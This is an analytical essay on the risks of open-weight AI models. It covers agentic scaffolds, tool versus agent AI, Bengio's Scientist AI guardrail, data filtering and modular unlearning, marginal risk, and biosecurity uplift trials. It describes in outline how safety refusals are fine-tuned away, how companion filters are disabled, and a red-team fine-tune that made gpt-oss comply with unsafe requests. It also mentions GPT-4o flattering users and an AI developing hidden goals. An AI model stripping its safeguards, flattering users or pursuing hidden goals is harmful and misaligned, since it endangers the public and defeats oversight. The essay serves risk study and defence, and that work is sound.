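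Agency, in the practical sense of being able to finish a long task, therefore belongs to the model and its software together. Those who attribute agency to training are right that connecting a command line to a 2-billion-parameter model does not produce a competent hacker. But this point is weaker as a reason to exempt downloadable models from restrictions, because the largest open-weight models aren't small and the best model that fits on a laptop keeps improving.

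A developer who releases a model with poor agent skills can't assume it will stay that way, because other people can also add the missing training later. *AgenticQwen* (2026) describes small models trained for tool use, and its developers published their training code and the software that generates the training data. The paper acknowledges that such models still struggle with open-ended tasks, and that deep searches require more text than its 8- and 30-billion-parameter models can take in.

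### Tools and agents before language models

People argued about this well before anyone could download a capable language model. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with dangers from advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage, with replies from readers.

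Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. The tool then reports that action and the reasons for it, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the execution, so they could build very capable AI and leave out the execution. Such a system would have no goals of its own, and so no reason to deceive anyone.

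Several readers replied that people would turn tools into agents because agents are faster and more useful. Human approval is also a poor safeguard when the person doesn't understand the plan. One reader imagined a program that works out how to achieve peace on earth and asks the user to press Enter. The user does, and within two years the plan has killed everyone.

Karnofsky had already considered the worry that people would build agents to gain power, and thought the right response was security measures to stop them from launching unsafe ones. A downloaded model still cleanly separates calculating from executing, because the model returns text and a scaffold carries out any actions. But with open weights, the user decides whether to add the execution step.

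In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. If a human accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, even an infinitely fast program only doubles the system's speed. The owner therefore gains more from removing the human as the AI improves.

The other reason is that an agent can become more intelligent by choosing which data to learn from, how long to think and what to try next. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't show how large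 the advantage is.

Very general abilities appeared in software that only produces text, which fits Karnofsky's picture better than the view of critics who thought they would require an agent. Developers then trained that software to use tools and sold it as agents, as Gwern expected. Neither essay was about open weights, but Gwern's economic argument applies to them directly. If agents are more useful, many people who download a chat model will connect it to tools.

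### AI that is non-agentic by design

Developers can avoid building an agent by leaving out the tools or by training a model that has no goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lead author of the *International AI Safety Report*, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to attempt the second approach. Waters (2025), in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, reported that it began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million.

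*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as resting on three properties, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge). An ordinary chat model without tools has few affordances but, on this account, is usually goal-directed, because its developers trained it to follow instructions and rewarded it for answers people liked. Even a model trained only to predict text can pursue a goal if a scaffold puts that goal in the prompt, because the model continues as a person with that goal probably would.

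Bengio's alternative, called Scientist AI, would take a question and a possible answer and return the probability that the answer is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets two main requirements for its training. First, the training data must separate facts from claims. For example, "AI will never surpass humans" would be treated as something a person wrote, which the system has to explain but need not believe. Second, training must never reward the system for the effects of its predictions on the world, since that would teach it to influence events.

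A separate guardrail decides whether to release an answer. It compares the predicted probability of harm if the system answers, p₁, with the probability if it stays silent, p₀, and withholds the answer when

ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a limit chosen in advance. If answering would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the left side is about 0.70, so a system with α set at 0.5 would say nothing.

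The paper's main result is a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions to get serious harm past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible predictors do this and that training does not favour them. If both assumptions hold, the probability is small.

So far this is mostly theory. The paper states what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The case covers hidden goals in the predictor itself, but not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of it. LawZero is now working on agentic versions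 of its own.

Even a finished Scientist AI could be turned into an agent if users could download its weights. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and have a scaffold carry out the answers, as in the file-sorting loop. Their defence is the guardrail, but this is a check in the software that deploys the predictor, so a person running downloaded weights could presumably leave it out. Most of the dispute over open weights concerns users' goals, while the design addresses the danger that an AI develops goals nobody gave it.

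### What a rule could exempt

A regulator can check whether a deployment is agentic by asking what tools the system has, what permissions it holds and who approves its actions. A bank that offers customers a chatbot with no tools can keep tools out of it and prove this to an inspector. An exemption for non-agentic AI makes sense for such a deployment, at least for the risks of software acting on its own.

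An exemption for models that aren't agents is much harder to apply to a file of weights. No such file has tools or permissions, so exempting models that lack them would cover every open-weight model, including the most capable. Exempting models that their developers intended for chat would be little better, because that intention doesn't bind anyone who downloads the file. The remaining option is to measure how well a model performs as an agent once someone has given it a scaffold.

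Some developers already accept a similar standard for risk assessment. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote voluntary guidance for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models. They advise developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could make it do with further training, and to test it again when its tool use or agent abilities change materially. They don't propose an exemption for non-agentic models, but anyone who does would need tests of this kind.

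Whether a model qualified for an exemption could depend on the scaffold used to test it. Suppose a rule exempted models that fix fewer than 50 of the 100 bugs used by Zhao and colleagues. Qwen3-Coder-Next would qualify easily if tested with AutoCodeRover but fail if tested with OpenHands. Between them, the six scaffolds fixed 79 different bugs with this model, so even the best single result may understate what determined users could achieve. A regulator would have to try several scaffolds, give the model some training for agent tasks, and set the limit low enough to allow for scaffolds that nobody has written yet.

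A low limit would restrict many useful models, since fixing bugs is ordinary work. It would also fail to prevent text-only harms, because a model that fails every long task can still give someone dangerous advice. If a better scaffold later raised an exempt model above the limit, the regulator could withdraw the exemption, but people would already have the weights.

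## Why safeguards are hard to keep and releases cannot be recalled

A regulator who changes their mind about a published model can't get the weights back. The main security argument for controlling release builds on this:

1. People can remove the safeguards that a developer trains into open weights.
2. Nobody can monitor what people do with a model on their own machines.
3. Nobody can withdraw the copies.
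4. The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which anyone can control the model.
5. Developers should therefore not publish a sufficiently dangerous model unless its safeguards will last.

The argument applies to text-only use as much as to agents. It is narrower than a case for banning open weights, because it covers only models that are dangerous enough, and a developer could meet its condition by building better safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted most of the premises, writing that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them after release. But he opposed a ban and asked for safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

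### Safeguards in the model and in the service

Developers safeguard a model by training refusals into its weights. The provider of a closed model also adds filters, logs and account bans to its service. Someone who runs a downloaded copy faces only the refusals.

Developers can publish filters along with the weights, and Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have all released companion models that screen requests and answers. These filters help a company protect its own customers, but they do nothing against a user who wants the harmful answer, because anyone who has the model can trivially disable them (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

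Removing the refusals takes only a little more work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, cites an early experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. According to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, removal used to require time and deep expertise but became much easier in 2026. Refusals can also weaken by accident when a company fine-tunes a model on harmless examples.

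Removing safeguards is also common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found 3,471 models from January 2024 to March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Other people had turned these into 8,164 compressed copies that can run on ordinary computers. Not counting these copies, about 89 new models appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

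These figures measure supply and are weak evidence of harm. Some entries contain the same weights, and 10a Labs used a language model to classify the entries. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on such models and judged a quarter of them explicitly malicious. The rest, which included general chatbots and document-processing software, could serve lawful or harmful purposes.

Defenders of open weights reply that most people run a model as supplied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, though it raises concerns about highly motivated ones. Refusals probably stop some people who ask on impulse. But the skill barrier is weaker than it looks, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share a modified copy that users with no expertise can download.

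Another reply is that closed models are misused too. Jailbreaks that get past both refusals and filters often take little effort to find, and *MAIAM* cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service. But a closed model's provider can still respond after discovering the problem, while a developer of open weights can only try to do better with the next model.

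### Private use and permanent copies

Some tools can trace open-weight models, but they don't show what prompts people give the models or what they do with them. A developer can hide a watermark, a recognisable pattern, in a model's weights or in the text it generates. Casper and colleagues report that current text watermarks can become undetectable after common changes to the model, such as quantization or fine-tuning. Other methods work out which models were derived from which, but applying them to a whole site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

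Misuse of a privately run model can still be detected, though. A fraudster still has to send the emails, and a poisoner still has to buy the ingredients, so the police can investigate those acts as they would if no model had been involved. But there is no provider to notice suspicious questions and give an early warning.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

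A takedown can still make a model harder to find. One account that held 936 of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs survey has since disappeared from Hugging Face. But other accounts, sites and people who downloaded the models hold copies of many of the same ones.

Closed weights can also be stolen, and a developer can't recall a stolen model any more than a published one. But a thief has good reasons not to share the model, whereas publication gives it to everyone at once. Theft matters most for the threat from hostile governments, and keeping weights closed is little protection against them because they can train their own models. Amodei suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret.

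The best objection to the worry about permanence is that old models stop mattering as defenders gain better tools and software companies fix the flaws those models could find. Few people worry about the models of 2023, even though they are still available to download. The objection is strong where defences can be installed quickly. It is weaker for biology, where Amodei expects that defending against a new pandemic virus would take years even in the best case. Old models can also improve after release, because people keep giving them better scaffolds and more training.

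Publication is the last point at which a developer controls a model, but developers can approach it in stages. They can give the model to a few testers first, or offer it only through an API for a while, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping some of a model's layers on the developer's servers while the rest runs on the user's machine, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Another idea is to publish the weights in encrypted form, but in practice that works only for tiny models, with tens of millions of parameters. A developer who decides not to publish also cannot stop a competitor from releasing a similar model, which is why the marginal risk of a release, the subject of the next section, is so important.

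The conclusion also depends on when a model becomes "sufficiently dangerous". According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to build the capacity to monitor open-weight models and to act if their capabilities grew. If a model does become that dangerous, the next question is whether any safeguard can still work after the weights are published.

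### Why suppressed knowledge comes back

A model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training comes later and changes how the model uses that knowledge but leaves it in the weights, so a little further training can make the model provide it again.

Researchers have tried "unlearning", which alters a finished model so that it can no longer use certain knowledge. One method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards random values when the text concerns a forbidden subject, and holds it steady on other subjects. Circuit breaking similarly redirects the internal activity that harmful text produces. In other methods, the developer simulates someone retraining the model for harm, adjusts the weights so that the simulated attempt fails, and repeats this many times.

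Defences meant to survive fine-tuning have not lasted well. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly after a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when outside teams test these defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps, even where the inventors reported resistance to thousands of examples. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Methods that rehearse attacks during training also prepare a model only for the narrow kind of attack that the developer simulated.

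### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The most durable safeguard so far is to keep the model from learning the material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in what the researchers had removed from the training text.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks every document against a list of technical terms drawn from 24,453 biology papers and passes any document containing fewer than two of them. This clears about 92% of documents with very little computation. In the second stage, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples identifies which of the remaining documents are really about the dangerous subject. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. In the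 strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had caught, which was 8.4% of the main training text and certainly included much that was harmless.

They tested the models on non-hazardous biology related to weapons. The standard test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models scored near chance on that version, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

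O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not weaken the effect of filtering, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. The many organisations that adapt a model with no bad intent could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident.

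Removing whole documents is crude because it can discard a useful article over one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. A classifier identified the medical tokens, and the researchers either replaced them with a blank placeholder or left them in the text but did not train the model to predict them.

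Replacing them worked better. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of about 30. The largest model also scored near chance on two medical exams but lost only a little knowledge of biology. It was easier to teach to refuse medical questions than an unfiltered model, which is surprising, since one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise it.

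Filtering training data also works outside language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of biological models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models got worse at viral proteins and stayed as good at other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step beyond filtering. They removed medical documents from the training text, then used some of them to train the model in reverse. After every 50 ordinary steps, their software took one step that made the medical text less likely instead of more likely. They measured how much medical fine-tuning it then took for the model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

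| Safeguard | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning (RMU) | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with reverse steps | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the larger model, the reverse steps made recovery about 20 times as slow as filtering alone, requiring roughly twenty books' worth of text instead of one. That is still only 2 million tokens, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

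This seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models withstood 300 million tokens. The results probably differ mostly because the two teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of particular facts, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical prose in general, which can improve quickly once a model picks up the vocabulary and style. The subjects and model sizes also differed. "Tamper-resistant" has no single meaning, so a developer who uses the term should describe the test along with the number.

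### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering training data produces a single model that lacks the removed knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers who need virology. Training a separate model for each kind of customer would be far too expensive at the largest scale. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to avoid both problems called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

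A language model consists of a stack of layers. GRAM adds a few small groups of extra neurons to each layer, one group for each sensitive subject. The main part of such a layer then computes

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where x is the input to the layer and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, both the core and the virology module help to predict the next word. The virology module always learns from the result, while the shared weights learn from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Virology knowledge therefore collects mostly in its own module, and the developer can delete that module afterwards.

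The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as never training on it, with little loss in other areas. Because each module can be kept or deleted, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

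Roland and colleagues score each version by the fraction of training an ordinary model needs to predict the same text equally well. A score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model, and a lower score on a deleted subject means better removal. GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when half the training data had no labels, with scores on the deleted subjects of 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. Filtering leaves unlabelled virology in the general training text, whereas GRAM's virology module seems to absorb much of it.

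The method suits open-weight releases in principle. A developer could delete the virology module, publish the rest of the model, and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories through an API. The developer would have to delete the module before publication, because any user could switch a disabled module back on.

The evidence is still preliminary. The team's fine-tuning attack used about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a larger attack to restore part of the knowledge. They tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and had not worked out how to combine GRAM with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic states in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

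Removal improves with scale, for both filtering and GRAM, in the sense that larger models fall further behind an ordinary model of the same size. But the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge in a shorter account of the work. Security depends on this absolute ability, since an attacker cares whether the model can help, not how it compares with a version nobody released.

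### Giving a model what it never learned

A model trained on filtered data can still answer questions about a subject missing from its training if a user pastes a relevant scientific paper into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the team's defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied text.

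How much this matters depends on who is using the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. But finding the right paper takes expertise, and human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. The same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks knowledge of the field would also be a worse research assistant. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

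The other way to restore the knowledge is further training, and computing power is hardly an obstacle. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which anyone can rent. O'Brien and colleagues place more hope in the difficulty of obtaining good training text. The harmless research collection they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests, and a hazardous one would require rarer expertise. This might stop a lone amateur but would not stop a government. It is also unclear how good the text has to be for the training to work.

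### Where the research falls short

Filtering seems to work best on a whole field of technical knowledge. It works poorly on attitudes, such as a willingness to produce abuse or comply with harmful requests, because a model can pick these up without any special facts. It does not always work on knowledge either. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and they suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal. Cyber security is especially hard to filter because fixing a flaw and exploiting it take much the same knowledge, so a developer who filtered out hacking could end up with a model that is bad at protecting software.

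Nobody knows whether a very capable model could work out dangerous knowledge from innocent text, or how strictly training text must be filtered across many languages. Teaching a model false information instead of filtering has not helped so far. When O'Brien and colleagues added invented biology to the training text, the models often did better on the dangerous questions.

Developers have published little about how they protect open-weight models from harmful modification. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. The developers of six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone fine-tunes its model, gpt-oss, for harm, and no developer mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Some may have done more than they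 reported, but they have little commercial reason to, since such work is expensive and mostly benefits other people.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning. There is no standard procedure for this. A rule requiring "safeguards that last" would have to state how much retraining a model must withstand, on what material, and whether the tester may also give the model documents or a search tool. Every known safeguard fails with enough training on enough data, so the rule would in effect set how much of each an attacker needs to misuse the model.

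## How much a local text-only model adds to existing risks

Removing a model's safeguards matters only if the model then helps someone do harm they would have found harder without it. A person who asks a local model how a well-known scam works could have used a search engine, asked a closed model or downloaded an older open one. Researchers therefore measure a model's uplift, which is how much it improves a person's ability to do something compared with the other means they have. They also measure marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already pose.

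*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk. The analyst identifies a threat and who would carry it out, assesses how serious the existing risk is, and reviews existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, including work on phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

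The method can also count against release. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images, because people were already fine-tuning open image models to depict particular victims. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws (the next section covers later developments).

### Two more successes in a thousand attempts

Marginal risk is the difference between two expected values:

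marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The expected harm from one kind of misuse is roughly the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the average harm of a success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt a type of fraud 1,000 times a year and 1.0% of attempts succeed. A new model raises the success rate to 1.2%, a 20% uplift, so expected successes rise from 10 to 12. If each one costs the victim $50,000, the release adds $100,000 of harm a year. If each success were instead a deadly epidemic, the same uplift would add two epidemics a year, which would be a catastrophe. A small uplift can therefore matter a great deal for biological weapons, even if very few people ever try to make one.

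A release can also add risk without any uplift. Privacy is one of the main things a local model offers. If free, private access encourages another 200 attempts and the success rate stays at 1.0%, there are again 12 successes. An experiment that measures only how well people perform would not detect the extra attempts.

The harm "without it" is the harder part of the formula to estimate. A model may explain a subject much better than a search engine but no better than an open model published a month earlier. Its marginal risk is then large if the baseline is the search engine and close to zero if the baseline is the earlier model. Kapoor and colleagues note that a closed model is not necessarily a safe baseline, since its safeguards can fail too. Zhang points out that analysts can only compare results if they use the same baseline, and that establishing one is often difficult.

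### The same addition five times over

The main objection to using marginal risk as the measure is that small increases add up, while each new model is compared with a baseline that already includes the earlier ones. In the invented example, if five models appeared one after another and each raised the success rate by another 0.2 percentage points, together they would raise it by one percentage point.

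| Release | Success rate | Successes per year | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 10 | – | – |
| First | 1.2% | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1.4% | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 1.6% | 16 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | 1.8% | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Fifth | 2.0% | 20 | 2 | 10 |

A regulator who allowed any release that added no more than three successful frauds would approve all five, and the total would double. The problem is worse when two developers are about to publish similar models. Each can argue that its own release adds almost nothing because the other's will happen anyway. Both could be right, even though the two releases together would raise the risk.

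The reply is that marginal risk correctly describes a developer's choice. Withholding the fifth model would prevent two successes a year, not ten, because people already have the other four. Defences may also improve enough to offset each release. If better fraud filters cut the success rate by 0.2 points after each one, the rate never rises above 1.2%. This is only partly reassuring, because the same filters would have pushed the rate well below 1.0% if nobody had released the models.

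Bengio and colleagues present marginal risk as one possible approach in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They warn that it is complex to estimate and depends on context, and that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one even when each looks acceptable. They don't say how a regulator should account for both problems.

A regulator could use both measures, assessing the marginal risk of each release and setting a fixed limit on total risk to keep small increases from adding up. With a limit of 15 successes in the example, the regulator would stop the third release. The limit has to apply before publication, because nobody can withdraw a model once it is published.

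### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A model could guide a person through making a biological weapon by text alone, and this is the most feared harm that doesn't require an AI agent. OpenAI studied this risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. This left its general abilities largely intact. They then trained it to use a web browser while answering biology questions, some of which required finding deliberate errors in laboratory procedures.

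They compared the result with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three of the best open models at the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
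| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with a browser |

OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had rated o3 below that level. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was also below that level. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They acknowledge the accumulation objection, which concerns findings like this one, and advise developers to consider absolute risk too, in case a series of releases reaches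 a dangerous level without any one clear jump.

The study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the open models of the time, because the team didn't give those models the same hostile training. It may also understate what a determined attacker could get out of gpt-oss, because the training data were limited and the supporting software was simple. The tested model also had a browser, and OpenAI had found that browsing substantially improves scores on biology tests, so a local copy without internet access would probably do worse than the table suggests.

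The closed baseline, o3, was also lower than it could have been, because OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology the month before. The comparison therefore showed that gpt-oss fell below the High threshold, not that it was weaker than every product a closed provider offered. In the cyber half of the study, the extra training made little difference and gpt-oss stayed below o3.

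### Answering questions and working in a laboratory

All of these biology tests measured what a model could write, not whether people do better with its help. Whether they do depends heavily on the task.

Language models greatly improve novices' performance on written biology questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Across several tests, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a virology troubleshooting test, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. The estimated odds of a correct answer were about four times as high with a model, and more than two and a half times as high at the low end of the estimate.

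Laboratory work requires manual skill, judgement and patience as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

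This is close to text-only use of a local model, in which a person asks for advice and then does the work. The models were hosted, but the researchers had the models' safety classifiers switched off, which removed one of the main differences between hosted and local models.

Four of the people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of those without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further before failing and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

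In a later analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold uplift from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a doubling. The team had planned for success rates on the core tasks of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

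A model could plausibly give a large benefit on written tasks and only a modest one in the laboratory, but the exact size of the gap means little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against comparing uplift estimates from such different settings. It recommends measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. A model may help greatly with one of these and hardly at all with another, which a single uplift figure would not show.

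### Was the obstacle clumsy hands or bad advice?

The trial seemed to confirm that the need for hands-on skill, which a text model can't supply, protects the public. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the core tasks and attributes the failures partly to the models. The original results had indicated that 56 people with models requested the right materials and only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that most failures happened at the bench.

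But many of the 56 had requested several materials, and only some of those were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people who requested anything used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more chose the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. This is about twice the 21% from the original count.

If all 60 had received correct advice and then worked equally well, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This figure is optimistic because the people who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. Still, better models can help people choose materials through text alone. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the older models handled badly written prompts much less well. They expect that trials with newer models could find a larger effect.

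*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on lab inexperience for protection, since the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site results partly support this. In the group of novices without AI, more than half managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But about 93% of the whole group failed to complete the core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks of paid time. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Inexperience seems to stop most people at present, but it is uncertain how much longer it will do so as advice improves.

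### A trial with Kimi K3

A smaller trial from November 2026 used newer models but tested only planning, with no laboratory work. The developers of a model called Beam ran it to find out whether releasing Beam would give novices more help than Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Twenty participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, under aliases and with no other help.

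The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero, so the averages depend on three people: one Beam user who scored about 4 points and two Kimi K3 users who averaged about 33. The trial also had no internet-only group, so it can't show how much either model helped.

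The choice of Kimi K3 as the baseline illustrates the accumulation objection. In August 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 and other models of that summer. Fifteen months later, Beam's developers could compare their model with a stronger one. A release that adds nothing to Kimi K3 could still add a good deal to what the public had in 2025, and neither comparison would measure the total change.

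### From laboratory success to actual risk

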